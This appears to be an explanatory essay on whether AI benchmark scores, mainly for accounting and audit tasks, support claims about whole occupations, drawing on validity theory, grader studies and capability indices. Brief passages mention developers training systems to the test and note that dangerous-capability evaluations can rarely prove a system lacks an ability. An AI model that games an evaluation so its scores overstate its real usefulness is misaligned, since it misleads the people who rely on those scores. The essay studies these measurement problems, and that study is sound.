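# When AI Results on Test Tasks Carry Over to Real Occupations

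## What must hold for a test score to show that AI can do a job?

Researchers and companies measure what AI systems can do largely with task suites, or benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Many early suites consisted of short questions, while newer ones often imitate paid work, such as reconciling accounts or completing an audit form. People then cite the scores as evidence for claims about whole occupations. Barton (2026), in *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, compared AI models with twelve junior accountants and found the models faster and more accurate on "medium-length, well-defined accounting tasks". The headline above the article made the broader claim that AI now outperforms junior accountants.

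The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, uses the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between test results and practical usefulness. According to the report, test performance often seems to overstate practical utility because tests do not capture the full complexity of real tasks. How well a score supports a claim about work depends on which parts of that work the test leaves out.

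### How a task suite works

Accounting is a convenient example because it has several detailed test suites. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) describes 160 tasks that Mercor, the company behind Barton's study, built with the finance-software firm Ramp. The tasks are set in ten invented companies whose books stop at the end of a month. For each task, the system receives a short request, like one a manager might send an accountant, and has to find the right files itself. In one practice task, it must reconcile a law firm's record of costs paid on behalf of clients with the firm's general ledger and look for misclassified costs.

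A language model only produces text, so testers run it inside a harness, a program that passes the request to the model, carries out the actions in the model's output (such as opening a spreadsheet or running code) and returns the results, repeating this until the model gives a final answer. A grader, human or automatic, decides whether the answer is good enough. The grader in APEX-Accounting is a second AI model, which goes through a list of yes-or-no checks that accountants wrote, with almost fourteen checks per task on average. Its verdicts matched those of the majority of three human experts on 97.1% of a sample of 1,687 checks.

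The same runs can yield very different scores depending on what is counted, so a score means little unless we know what it counts. In *FinancialAuditBench*, Huang, Babu and colleagues (2026) had AI systems complete workpapers, the spreadsheets in which auditors record their procedures and conclusions. Claude Opus 5.5 satisfied 95.84% of the checks. It satisfied every check on a workpaper in 69.17% of its attempts, and it did so in all eight attempts on 44.44% of the tasks. If every attempt at every task had the same independent 69% chance of success, the system would succeed in all eight attempts on only about 5% of tasks. So it gets some workpapers right nearly every time and others much less often. An employer would get far more out of the system if they could tell the two groups apart in advance.

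### How an occupation differs from a list of tasks

The usual list of what people do at work is O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks. For accountants and auditors, O\*NET's *How do they match* lists preparing tax returns, developing budgets, analysing financial statements, writing up audit findings and reporting to management. O\*NET also includes advising clients on matters such as long-range tax and estate plans.

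Even a complete list of tasks would leave out parts of the job, such as deciding which task to do next, noticing that a document is missing, asking for it, and answering for the result. Official statistics give a rough idea of what the list omits. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Accountants and auditors*, 97.2% of people in the occupation needed more than basic people skills in 2024, and 20.2% had to supervise others.

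### The steps from a score to an occupation

A typical claim is, "The system scores 80% on accounting tasks, so it can do most of an accountant's work." The conclusion is about a target, meaning the work, setting, people and period the speaker has in mind. Reaching that conclusion from the score takes seven steps.

1. From the scored tasks to similar tasks. The system has to do about as well on new tasks of the same kind. It may not if its developers trained it on the test questions, or if the sample is small or skewed. Benchek and colleagues deliberately kept invented companies on whose tasks three leading models had scored poorly, so their suite is probably harder for AI than a random draw from the same pool.

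2. From the score to an ability. On the law-firm task, the model Muse Spark 1.1 satisfied 11 of 24 checks. It matched the ledgers and caught a labelling slip, but it missed the error at the centre of the task, $23,500 of contract lawyers' fees in the wrong account. Anyone who reads its 46% as a measure of accounting judgement is reading it generously.

3. From the sampled tasks to the occupation's tasks. APEX-Accounting covers four kinds of month-end bookkeeping and omits tax, audit and external reporting, all of which accountants do. Coverage across the economy is thinner still: Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matches 29 task suites to 924 of O\*NET's 18,797 tasks.

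4. From the grader's verdict to usable work. Huang and colleagues warn that a workpaper can pass and still contain errors outside the ten or so points their grader checks. They also found the systems' notes tiring to review, with too much on how the system reached an answer and too little on what the evidence showed.

5. From test conditions to workplace conditions. The synthetic client files in FinancialAuditBench supply much of the evidence an auditor needs, with few of the usual errors and ambiguities. Actual clients can send incomplete and contradictory records, and auditors spend weeks requesting information from them.

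6. From the system alone to the system among people. In an office somebody assigns the work and reads what comes back. Senior accountants in Choi and Xie's *Human + AI in Accounting* (2025) stepped in when the software's confidence dropped, while junior staff were more likely to accept answers that it had flagged as uncertain, according to Stanford GSB, Stanford University's business school. The same software, with the same score, gave the junior staff smaller gains.

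7. From the tasks to the occupation. A system might do each listed task well and still lack what joins them together. Benchek and colleagues excluded every task that needs a human in the loop. They acknowledge that this removes a skill staff accountants use constantly: knowing when to ask a question instead of proceeding on an assumption.

Narrower claims need fewer steps. A firm that wants help with month-end reconciliations can skip the last step and most of the third if its accountants will check every line. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule that the wider the conceptual gap between what testers measured and what someone claims, the stronger the evidence has to be. Its example is a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. This result is fair evidence that the system can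 also solve linear algebra problems from a textbook, but weak evidence that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert.

They also separate two kinds of object that a claim may have. A criterion is something one can observe directly, such as whether a client accepts the finished accounts. A construct, such as mathematical reasoning or professional judgement, is an ability that nobody can observe directly and that testers have to infer. "Can do most of an accountant's work" sounds like a criterion, but people usually defend it by way of a construct: the system scored well, so it understands accounting, so it can do the work. (Good evidence for every step would still leave open whether the steps hold together as one argument.)

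### Level, ranking, trend and the effect of access

The 80% claim is about how much of the work the system does acceptably. People also cite scores to show that one system is better than another, that systems are improving, or that workers would do better with access to an AI system. Evidence that is enough to support one of these claims can be nearly worthless for another.

For a test score to show AI's level of performance, the grader's standard has to match that of the people who will use the work. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, Lyu and Thompson (2026) tested whether automatic graders meet this condition. People with experience in the occupation had rated AI answers to workplace tasks from 1 to 9, with 7 meaning just good enough to use without edits. Lyu and Thompson compared those ratings with the judgments of 33 versions of AI graders. All 33 put answers in the workers' order more often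 than chance would, but the share of answers they rated acceptable ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%, compared with 61.1% for the workers.

A grader can rank answers in the same order as workers do and still score them at a different level. Suppose a worker rates five case summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and a grader rates them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If a summary needs at least a 7 to be usable, the worker would use three and the grader none. More generally, replacing each score *x* with *ax* + *b*, where *a* is positive, preserves the order, but the choice of *b* can put the average anywhere. The workers' 61.1% is also only a reference point, because each answer had only one human rating.

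Less must hold for a ranking to carry over than for a score, because an error that shifts every system's score equally doesn't change the order. The order must still be the same in the target job, which depends on what counts as success there. In APEX-Accounting, Claude Fable 5 satisfied the largest share of checks. Muse Spark 1.1 narrowly led in the share of tasks solved at least once in eight attempts, with 21.5%, and GPT-5.6 Sol led in the share solved all eight times, with only 2.6%. A firm that can pick the best of several drafts might reasonably buy a different system from a firm that files the first one.

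Barton's article also reports a trend. By October 2026, several models scored at or near 100% on the same tasks where, eighteen months earlier, the best models had scored below the accountants' average of about 37%. If the tasks, the grader and the conditions stay fixed, a constant error in the scores doesn't affect the trend. The larger worry is that scores can rise faster than usefulness. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, note that developers sometimes train AI systems to the test, much as a school may drill its students for an entrance exam. Trends are also commonly expressed as a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which a system succeeds at a stated rate. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of software engineering in which the horizon for 80% success had doubled about every seven months.

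A system's score when working alone cannot show the causal effect of giving workers access to it. Measuring that effect requires comparing people who have the system with similar people who don't. In Choi and Xie's field data, the accounting firms had decided for themselves whether to use AI, so any difference might reflect the sort of firm that adopts it early. The two researchers therefore planned an experiment with about 300 accountants, some with AI assistance and some without. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises against stating only that "AI causes improvement" in some outcome. A proper report specifies what access the participants had, which effect the researchers estimated and over what period.

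### Tests can understate as well as overstate

Real work is often harder for AI than the test, but a test can also understate what a system can do. Benchek and colleagues varied how much each model could spend per task. On a budget of one dollar, Claude Fable 5 satisfied 11.8% of the checks, while Muse Spark 1.1 led with 47.2%. On fifty dollars, Claude Fable 5 satisfied 55.2% and was ahead. A tester who stopped at one dollar would have concluded that Claude Fable 5 could barely keep books and was far behind Muse Spark 1.1.

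Bengio and colleagues argue that the results of tests for dangerous abilities depend so much on the wording of the prompt and the choice of examples that testers can hardly ever prove that a system lacks such an ability.

Workplaces can also catch mistakes in ways that a test scoring a single attempt cannot. The AI system and the people, tools, checks and rules around it form a workflow, which can perform better than its weakest part. When Huang and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 review a set of completed workpapers, the share that passed every check rose from 28.89% to 62.22%. Across the models in that experiment, though, review made some workpapers worse.

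So neither a low score nor a high one shows whether a job will be automated. Errors that lower a score can also offset errors that raise it. A test with too small a budget and too lenient a grader may produce a roughly accurate score by accident, but the score will become inaccurate once someone corrects only one of these errors.

### Three bodies of theory

Researchers in other fields faced these problems long before AI researchers did. In psychometrics, the study of psychological and educational tests, construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the ability it is named after. For example, a test of "legal reasoning" should measure all of legal reasoning and nothing else. Some claims don't require establishing this. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that if Olympiad scores reliably predicted scores on linear algebra, one could use them to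 make that prediction even while experts disagreed about what "mathematical reasoning" is.

A finding has external validity if it holds for tasks, people, settings or outcomes other than those in the study. Development economists have argued about external validity for years, because a programme that works in a trial in one region may fail in another.

Transportability, from the formal theory of causal inference, is a stricter notion. An effect is transportable if it can be calculated for a target setting from a study done elsewhere plus some observations in the target. Suppose a trial finds that AI access helps senior accountants more than junior ones. Experience is then an effect modifier, meaning that the size of the effect depends on it. Another firm could estimate its own average effect by reweighting the trial's results for senior and junior accountants to match its own staff. This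 works only if the firm differs from the trial in no other relevant way (researchers draw such differences in selection diagrams) and if there is overlap, meaning that every kind of accountant at the firm also took part in the trial. Even then, the estimate applies only to the outcome that the trial recorded. If that outcome was a grader's verdict, the firm still has to find out how its staff's work would fare with clients.

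## Does a score measure the ability it is named after?

Calling Muse Spark 1.1's score on the law-firm task a measure of accounting judgement implies that the system passed some checks and failed others because of how much accounting judgement it has. But it may also have misread a spreadsheet, run out of budget or seen similar ledgers in training. A case for construct validity needs evidence that accounting judgement explains the score better than these alternatives do. In the 1950s, psychologists worked out how to gather such evidence for tests of people, and AI researchers now borrow their methods.

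### How an unobservable ability gets a meaning

We can use a score to make predictions without assuming it measures a particular construct, as the Olympiad example showed. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) addresses qualities such as anxiety, for which nobody has a fully adequate criterion.

Their solution was to let a construct take its meaning from the laws in which it occurs. They called a system of such laws a nomological network. Some laws connect the construct to things people can observe, and others connect it to other constructs. At least some laws must involve observable things, so that the network yields predictions that can turn out wrong.

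They illustrated this with an invented test, X, whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. We can use that correlation to predict sweating without interpreting what X measures. But if someone says that X measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it measures academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat too. Further studies can distinguish between these interpretations. Suppose X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. This pattern fits the anxiety interpretation but not the ambition one.

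A failed prediction is harder to interpret, because the fault may lie in the test, in the measure it was compared with or in the theory. People also have to accept the same network before they can agree on what the evidence shows. Suppose one researcher uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility. A study that convinces the second researcher that a test measures aggressiveness may convince the first that it doesn't. Similarly, one person may use "accounting judgement" to mean choosing the right account for a cost, while another means telling a client that the books can't be signed off.

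Cronbach and Meehl wanted an estimate of how much of the variation in test scores is explained by the construct, meaning the ability the test is supposed to measure, rather than a verdict of valid or invalid. They showed how to set rough bounds on that share. If creativity is defined as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least 16% (0.40 squared) of the reliable variation in its scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with performance on a laboratory puzzle that calls for creativity, a tentative lower bound on creativity's share is 36% (0.60 squared). Creativity would then account for between 36% and 84% of the reliable variation.

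Two tests can also agree because they share a method, even if they measure different traits. Every test combines a trait with a method of measuring it, and Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, showed that the method often affects scores more than the trait does. They asked researchers to measure several traits by several methods and compare all the correlations. Different measures of one trait should agree (convergent evidence), and should agree more than measures of different traits do (discriminant evidence). In 1934 data on schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings evidently depended more on how classmates rate each other than on courtesy.

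If an accounting suite and a legal suite use the same harness, the same style of checklist and the same AI grader, systems may rank in the same order on both for reasons unrelated to accounting or law. Having accountants and lawyers grade some of the work by hand would help separate the effects of these shared methods from ability in each field.

### Two threats to an accounting score

Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity belongs to the meaning people give to scores, not to the test itself. He named two threats to validity and thought both were at work in every assessment. Construct underrepresentation means that the test omits part of the ability. Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores differ for reasons other than the ability. Such reasons can lower a score, as when poor readers struggle with difficult prose in a test of subject knowledge,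 or raise it, as when a musician is asked to sight-read a piece she has already practised.

A hypothetical test suite contains 200 month-end accounting tasks set in invented companies. Each task comes with explicit instructions and all the files needed, and an AI grader checks the work against a checklist. The makers call the score "accounting judgement", and one system gets 80%.

The most likely omission is knowing what to do when the records are incomplete. Testers could remove a bank statement from half the folders, or add an invoice that contradicts the ledger, and score whether the system notices the problem and asks about it. If it still scores about 80%, leaving out such cases did little harm. If it carries on without asking and drops to 30%, the original test failed to measure a part of judgement that the system lacks.

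A second check is to give the suite to groups of people who ought to differ in the ability, as Cronbach and Meehl recommended. Senior accountants ought to have more judgement than students who have just finished a bookkeeping course. If the students score as well as the seniors, the suite probably tests little besides bookkeeping. That result would need careful interpretation, though, because a partner who hasn't reconciled an account in ten years might do badly on a good suite.

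The tasks may also be too easy for irrelevant reasons. The request in the law-firm task was to look for misclassified costs, which suggests that some exist. Testers could remove such hints and include ledgers without errors. A system that still finds the real errors and raises few false alarms did not need the hint; otherwise, it was probably relying on it. Messick thought realistic simulations were especially prone to this problem, because clues in the context make a complex task manageable. Managers in real offices also give hints, so whether a clue makes a score misleading depends on what the score is claimed to show.

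Familiarity with the questions is another source of irrelevant easiness. Testers can detect it by changing the names and figures in the questions, keeping the structure the same, and seeing whether scores fall. According to Cronbach and Meehl, a test has some validity as a measure of intellectual functioning if coaching improves pupils' schoolwork as well as their scores, but is a poor measure if coaching improves only the scores. By the same reasoning, when a developer trains a system on tasks like those in the suite, its work on unfamiliar companies' books should improve as well as its scores.

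Irrelevant difficulty would mean that a system knows the accounting but cannot handle the files. Testers can check for this by supplying the same figures as plain text. If the score rose sharply, much of the shortfall would be due to file handling, while an unchanged score would suggest that the problem was the accounting. But file handling is irrelevant only if the claim is about judgement. Messick made the same point about reading, which belongs in the score if the work one wants to predict requires it. Similarly, a firm that keeps its books in spreadsheets would want a system's trouble with spreadsheets to count.

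### Validity as an argument for one claim

Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, proposed a procedure that accounts for this dependence on the claim. The person proposing an interpretation or use writes down every inference and assumption needed to reach it from the test responses. Others then examine whether the argument is coherent and complete, and whether each part is plausible. The seven steps set out earlier, from a score to an occupation, outline such an argument.

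More ambitious claims need more support, but Kane adds that they also tend to be more useful, which may be why people keep making them. He also holds that evidence for an interpretation of a score does not justify a use of it. A firm that established that a suite measures skill at reconciliation would still need separate grounds for dismissing its junior staff because of the scores. Harmful consequences would count against the dismissals, but the scores might still measure the skill.

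In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek argues that the term "validity" has come to cover two incompatible concerns, score meaning and score use, and that this has held the theory back. Separating them is at least convenient in practice for AI, because a developer can study what a score means, but the consequences of using the score depend on the firm that adopts the system.

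### What reviewers found in AI benchmarks

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, examined the construct validity of two of the field's most influential benchmarks. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE is a group of English-language tasks that its makers presented as an evaluation of general language understanding. Neither began with a theory of the ability it was meant to measure. GLUE's makers collected 30 proposals through an informal survey of colleagues and filtered them largely on practical grounds, such as licensing and whether models still had room to improve. The selection barely touched on pragmatics, the way context shapes meaning. In one version of ImageNet, 45% of the images came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India.

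The claims were much broader than the tasks. In January 2021, Microsoft said one of its models had reached a milestone "toward general AI" because it had surpassed human performance on SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE. Raji and colleagues compare such benchmarks to a museum in a children's book that is supposed to contain everything. They argue that more data would not fix the benchmarks, just as more rooms would not fix the museum. They recommend using benchmarks for concrete, well-defined tasks and studying broad abilities with other methods, such as error analysis.

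Their cases are better evidence for the complaint about selection than for the conclusion that no dataset can measure a general ability. Psychological tests are also finite, but a finite test can still be evidence of something broad if its makers used a theory to choose the questions and then checked the theory's predictions.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how common such weaknesses are. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, dated from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and an AI model screened them down to 522. Then 29 experts read those and kept 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark. For each paper, the experts recorded how the benchmark's makers had defined the ability, chosen the tasks, scored the answers and defended their claims.

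Almost every paper had at least one weakness. The table lists the review's eight recommendations alongside its findings. Two of these findings are about GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems that Bean and colleagues used as a worked example.

| Recommendation | Finding |
|---|---|
| Define the ability | 78.2% of papers gave a definition; 47.8% of those definitions were contested |
| Measure only that ability | 21.1% required a structured answer format for at least some tasks, which can itself cause failures |
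| Choose representative tasks | 12.3% used only readily available datasets; another 27.0% used them in part |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | 42.6% took at least some tasks from existing benchmarks |
| Prepare for test questions leaking into training data | Models did significantly worse on new questions similar to GSM8K's |
| Compare models statistically | 16.0% reported uncertainty estimates or statistical tests |
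| Analyse the errors | GSM8K's makers published no error analysis |
| Justify the benchmark's validity | 53.4% presented evidence of construct validity |

Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks in the review used complete real-world tasks, which may be the review's most important figure for claims about work. Only 31.2% of the papers compared their results with a more realistic setting.

The percentages are approximate, because when two experts coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged only 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also excludes benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, and it predates the recent suites that imitate office work. A benchmark can still be good if its justification is missing. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid as a measure of school mathematics, and are doubtful only when people extend the result to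 "logical reasoning".

Their checklist is mainly for people who build benchmarks. Most people who cite a score did not build the test, and Salaudeen and colleagues offer them a method that starts from the claim. The user first asks whether the claim is about a criterion or a construct, then whether the test measured that same property, and finally whether the score supports the claim directly or only through an intermediate construct.

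The firm might claim, "The system will reconcile our clients' accounts correctly." Correct reconciliation is a criterion, but the suite measured it only for invented clients. The firm could defend the claim directly by showing that scores on the suite have predicted accuracy on its own clients' accounts. It could instead argue that a high score shows accounting skill and that a skilled system will handle any client's accounts, but it would then need evidence for both claims.

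The framework also separates five kinds of validity that Messick had combined into one. Besides construct and external validity, these are content validity (whether the tasks cover the relevant cases), criterion validity (whether scores agree with an accepted standard or a later outcome), and consequential validity (the effects of using the score). Separating them saves work, because a narrow claim may satisfy some of them trivially.

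### Does a capability term need a theory?

Someone can complete much of Kane's procedure without defining "reasoning". Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, considers this a serious gap. People who hear that a language model reasons well expect of it what they would expect of a person who reasons well, including related strengths such as a good memory. The word therefore leads them to make predictions that nobody has tested.

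Freiesleben's remedy is to write down the network before building the benchmark. He suggests starting from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely accepted account of human cognitive abilities. It treats reasoning as made up of narrow tasks, such as continuing a number sequence or completing a syllogism, and as correlated with other abilities, such as working memory. Researchers would build a test for each narrow task, combine the results into a reasoning score and check whether scores across many models fit the predicted pattern. For example, reasoning scores should rise with working memory and be unrelated to emotional intelligence. If the scores don't fit, either the tests or the network must change. Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first, because benchmark design is still immature.

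The two positions are closer than they look, since Freiesleben acknowledges that Kane himself thought claims about theoretical constructs typically require a nomological network. Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether to start with the meaning of the term or with the claim someone wants to make. Reynolds (2026) replies in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that one can examine whether a result carries over to new cases without defining "reasoning".

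Whether a capability term needs justifying depends on how much the argument relies on it. A firm with direct evidence that a system reconciles its accounts can drop the word "judgement" without weakening its case. But someone who argues that the system has judgement, and will therefore also cope with an audit, is using the word to draw a conclusion about work that nobody tested. That person needs either a theory connecting the two kinds of work or evidence from audits. Claims about whole occupations often rely on capability terms in this way.

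One objection to Freiesleben's proposal is practical. Psychologists have had the idea since 1955, but Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few of them test their measures against a network, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. Freiesleben expects AI researchers to find this easier because a model, unlike a person, can take any number of tests.

The other objection comes from the psychologist Denny Borsboom, who argues that correlations are never enough because a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and causes the differences in scores. Freiesleben replies that this standard is currently too demanding for language models. Researchers have traced some narrow behaviours, such as addition, to mechanisms inside a model, but they have not convincingly done so for anything as broad as reasoning.

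Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, also call for a theory of capability, but they mean a statistical model that connects ability to answers. They argue that anyone who reports an average score as a capability has already assumed one. In classical test theory, the observed score is

φ = θ + ε,

where θ is the true score and ε is random error that averages zero and does not depend on ability. Every question counts equally. Item response theory instead gives the probability of a correct answer to question *i* as

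σ(*a*ᵢθ − *b*ᵢ).

Here θ is the ability, *b*ᵢ reflects the question's difficulty, *a*ᵢ is how sharply the question separates strong from weak test-takers, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability.

The choice of scoring model can change how two systems compare. Suppose a test has two questions with *a* = 2 and two with *a* = 0.5. One system answers only the first pair correctly and another answers only the second pair correctly, so both average 50%. In item response theory, the estimate of ability θ rises with the sum of *a*ᵢ over the correct answers. That sum is 4 for the first system and 1 for the second, so the first gets the higher estimate.

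A theory of this sort makes the arithmetic explicit but leaves Freiesleben's question open, because the equations are the same whether θ stands for accounting judgement or skill with spreadsheets.

### Why an examination for people may mislead about AI

Suppose a person and a language model both pass a bar exam. The person can almost certainly do many things the exam didn't test, such as remembering next week what a client said today, or noticing that a letter refers to a document nobody has sent. Examiners can leave these skills out because people who can pass generally have them. So a pass supports conclusions about a person that go well beyond the questions, because we have long experience of how human abilities occur together.

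A model acquires its abilities differently from a person, so it may have one ability without the others that usually accompany it in people. The examination may therefore be broad enough for people but too narrow for models, even with the same questions and pass mark. Messick's account allows for this, since he held that scores depend on the respondent as well as the questions. Freiesleben also accepts that reasoning may relate to other abilities differently in a language model than in a person, in which case the network of relations described for humans would need revising.

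Exam questions reflect assumptions about the people who will answer them. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics contest that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A good score on AIME would not show that a model can handle larger numbers. Exams for people also rarely repeat a question in different words, because a person who understands one version will usually understand another. But small changes in wording can change a language model's answer.

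Jo and Wilson express this by adding terms to the classical equation:

φᵢ = θᵢ + *s*(*x*ᵢ) + *r*(*h*) + *g*(*c*) + εᵢ.

The score on question *i* now also depends on its wording *x*ᵢ, the model's settings *h* and the surrounding context *c*, such as standing instructions. Adding questions averages out the random error ε but does not remove a shift caused by using the same settings and context throughout, so a long test can give a precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

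Failing a test is no safer a guide to ability than passing one. A model might get the required answer format wrong and still draft a contract well, whereas a person who couldn't follow the format would probably struggle with the contract too. A model that passes the bar examination may have all the skills the exam doesn't test, but finding out takes evidence from models themselves on whether those that do well on one test also do well on others and at work.

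## Do scores predict performance on other tests and at work?

Calling an AI system generally capable means predicting that it will do well on tasks nobody has given it yet. A high score on known tests might predict a high score on a new test or good work in an office, but each prediction needs its own evidence. Researchers have plenty of data on how well tests predict other tests, and far less on how well they predict work.

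### Why scores on different tests rise together

If the systems that do well at mathematics also tend to do well at coding and writing, one underlying ability might explain all three results. Psychologists examine such explanations with factor analysis, which treats each score as a weighted sum of a few unobserved quantities, called factors, plus error. With a single factor, the score of system *m* on test *i* is

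*x*ᵢₘ = λᵢ*f*ₘ + *e*ᵢₘ,

where *f*ₘ is the system's value on the factor, λᵢ is the test's loading (how strongly its scores depend on the factor) and *e*ᵢₘ is error. If scores and factor are standardised and the errors are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.9 for mathematics, 0.8 for coding and 0.7 for writing would give correlations of 0.72 between mathematics and coding, 0.63 between mathematics and writing, and 0.56 between coding and writing. An analyst works backwards, looking for loadings that reproduce the correlations in the data.

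AI scores fit this pattern well. The research group Epoch AI compared 15 benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.79 within the same category and 0.68 across categories. Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 language models and found that a factor they named "Artificial General Ability" accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores (cited in Kearns, 2025, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*).

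Kearns suspected that such factors mostly reflect model size, since models with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) do better at almost everything. On 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language and reasoning problems, the average correlation between tasks was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicted, so size explains some of the correlation, but much of it remains.

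Kearns's standard factor analysis attributed 72% of the variation that the tasks shared to a single factor. When Kearns included size and related ability to scores by an S-shaped curve, three factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of it. The curve seems to explain most of this change, because Kearns got nearly the same split when he kept the curve but left out size. How dominant the general factor looks therefore depends partly on how the analyst scales the scores.

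### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses these correlations to combine results from dozens of benchmarks into one number per model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. They assume that a model's expected score on a benchmark is

σ(α(*C* − *D*)),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in item response theory. A model whose capability equals the difficulty gets 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is about a fifth of the possible combinations. The method can therefore compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models connect the tests they did take.

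Only the difference between *C* and *D* matters, so adding ten to every capability and every difficulty wouldn't change any prediction. The scale therefore needs fixed points. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A value of 160 doesn't correspond to any share of an occupation's tasks, though Epoch publishes curves that convert an index value into the expected score on each benchmark.

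The index predicts other test results well. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.95 between the index and another built from different benchmarks, across 118 model versions. Ho and colleagues used their capability estimates to predict time horizons, the length of tasks that models can complete. They fitted the relation on about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest, where it accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon.

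Ho and colleagues' equation fits less well where developers have specialised, and they acknowledge that a single number can't really capture a model's abilities. On a coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On a benchmark that involves images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower.

Such differences can matter to a buyer. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra an overall index of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 one of 164, but Claude Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164 on software engineering benchmarks alone.

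### What a general factor can show

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible reasons an AI model could score well on many different benchmarks. In a "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all. Similarly, a large company may have both better lawyers and a better canteen than a small one, though no single skill explains both. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

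The two worlds differ on work that no developer has trained a system to do. Suppose nobody has trained a system to chase a client for a missing invoice. In the deep world, the system should still get better at this as its scores on other tasks rise. In the contingent world, it may not improve until someone collects suitable training data.

Epoch AI found some evidence for the contingent world by breaking the scores into components, which are weighted sums of benchmark results. The largest component weighted all the benchmarks positively and accounted for about half the variation. A much weaker component separated Claude models, which were relatively strong at operating computers and weak at vision and advanced mathematics, from several OpenAI models. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models had not become exceptional at mathematics as a result. The evidence is thin because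 the weaker component was only borderline significant. Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual benchmark that models have not trained on and checking whether its scores rise with the rest, but outsiders don't know what the models have trained on.

A general factor justifies predicting a system's score on a new benchmark that resembles the old ones. It doesn't explain why the scores correlate, and we can't use it to predict performance in a kind of work until someone has measured how strongly that performance depends on the factor.

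### Forecasting progress and choosing a system

A very high correlation between test scores and performance at work can still be useless to someone buying a system. The figures below are invented. They show each system's score on a task suite and the percentage of its real jobs that clients accepted, for two generations of three systems each.

| System | Suite score | Jobs accepted |
|---|---|---|
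| Older A | 30 | 12 |
| Older B | 35 | 10 |
| Older C | 40 | 11 |
| Newer A | 70 | 32 |
| Newer B | 75 | 30 |
| Newer C | 80 | 31 |

Across all six systems, the correlation is about 0.97. Within each generation it is −0.5.

The high correlation between scores and accepted jobs comes almost entirely from the gap between the generations. Generation alone has a correlation of about 0.997 with accepted jobs, so knowing only whether a system is old or new predicts its accepted jobs better than knowing only its score. Anything else that grew from one generation to the next, such as training cost, would also correlate strongly with accepted jobs.

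A forecaster can still fit a straight line through the six points and predict that a system scoring 90 would have about 38% of its jobs accepted. That forecast assumes that scores and acceptance rates will keep rising together as they did before, and it is effectively based on two observations, one per generation.

The 0.97 doesn't help a firm choose among the three newer systems. The top scorer would get 31% of its jobs accepted and the bottom scorer 32%. This doesn't show that low scores are better either, because a correlation across only three systems is very weak evidence. The firm would do better to try all three on its own files or buy the cheapest.

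Real data have the same problem. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks with few results spread over a long period will show higher correlations, since models released years apart differ on almost any task. The correlation among systems released at about the same time is a better test of whether scores distinguish current systems.

### Whether the same score means the same ability

Comparisons between people and AI systems are also difficult because a test may lack measurement invariance. A test has measurement invariance if test-takers with the same ability have the same expected score, whichever group they belong to. In item response theory, this requires each question to have the same difficulty *b* and sharpness *a* for both groups.

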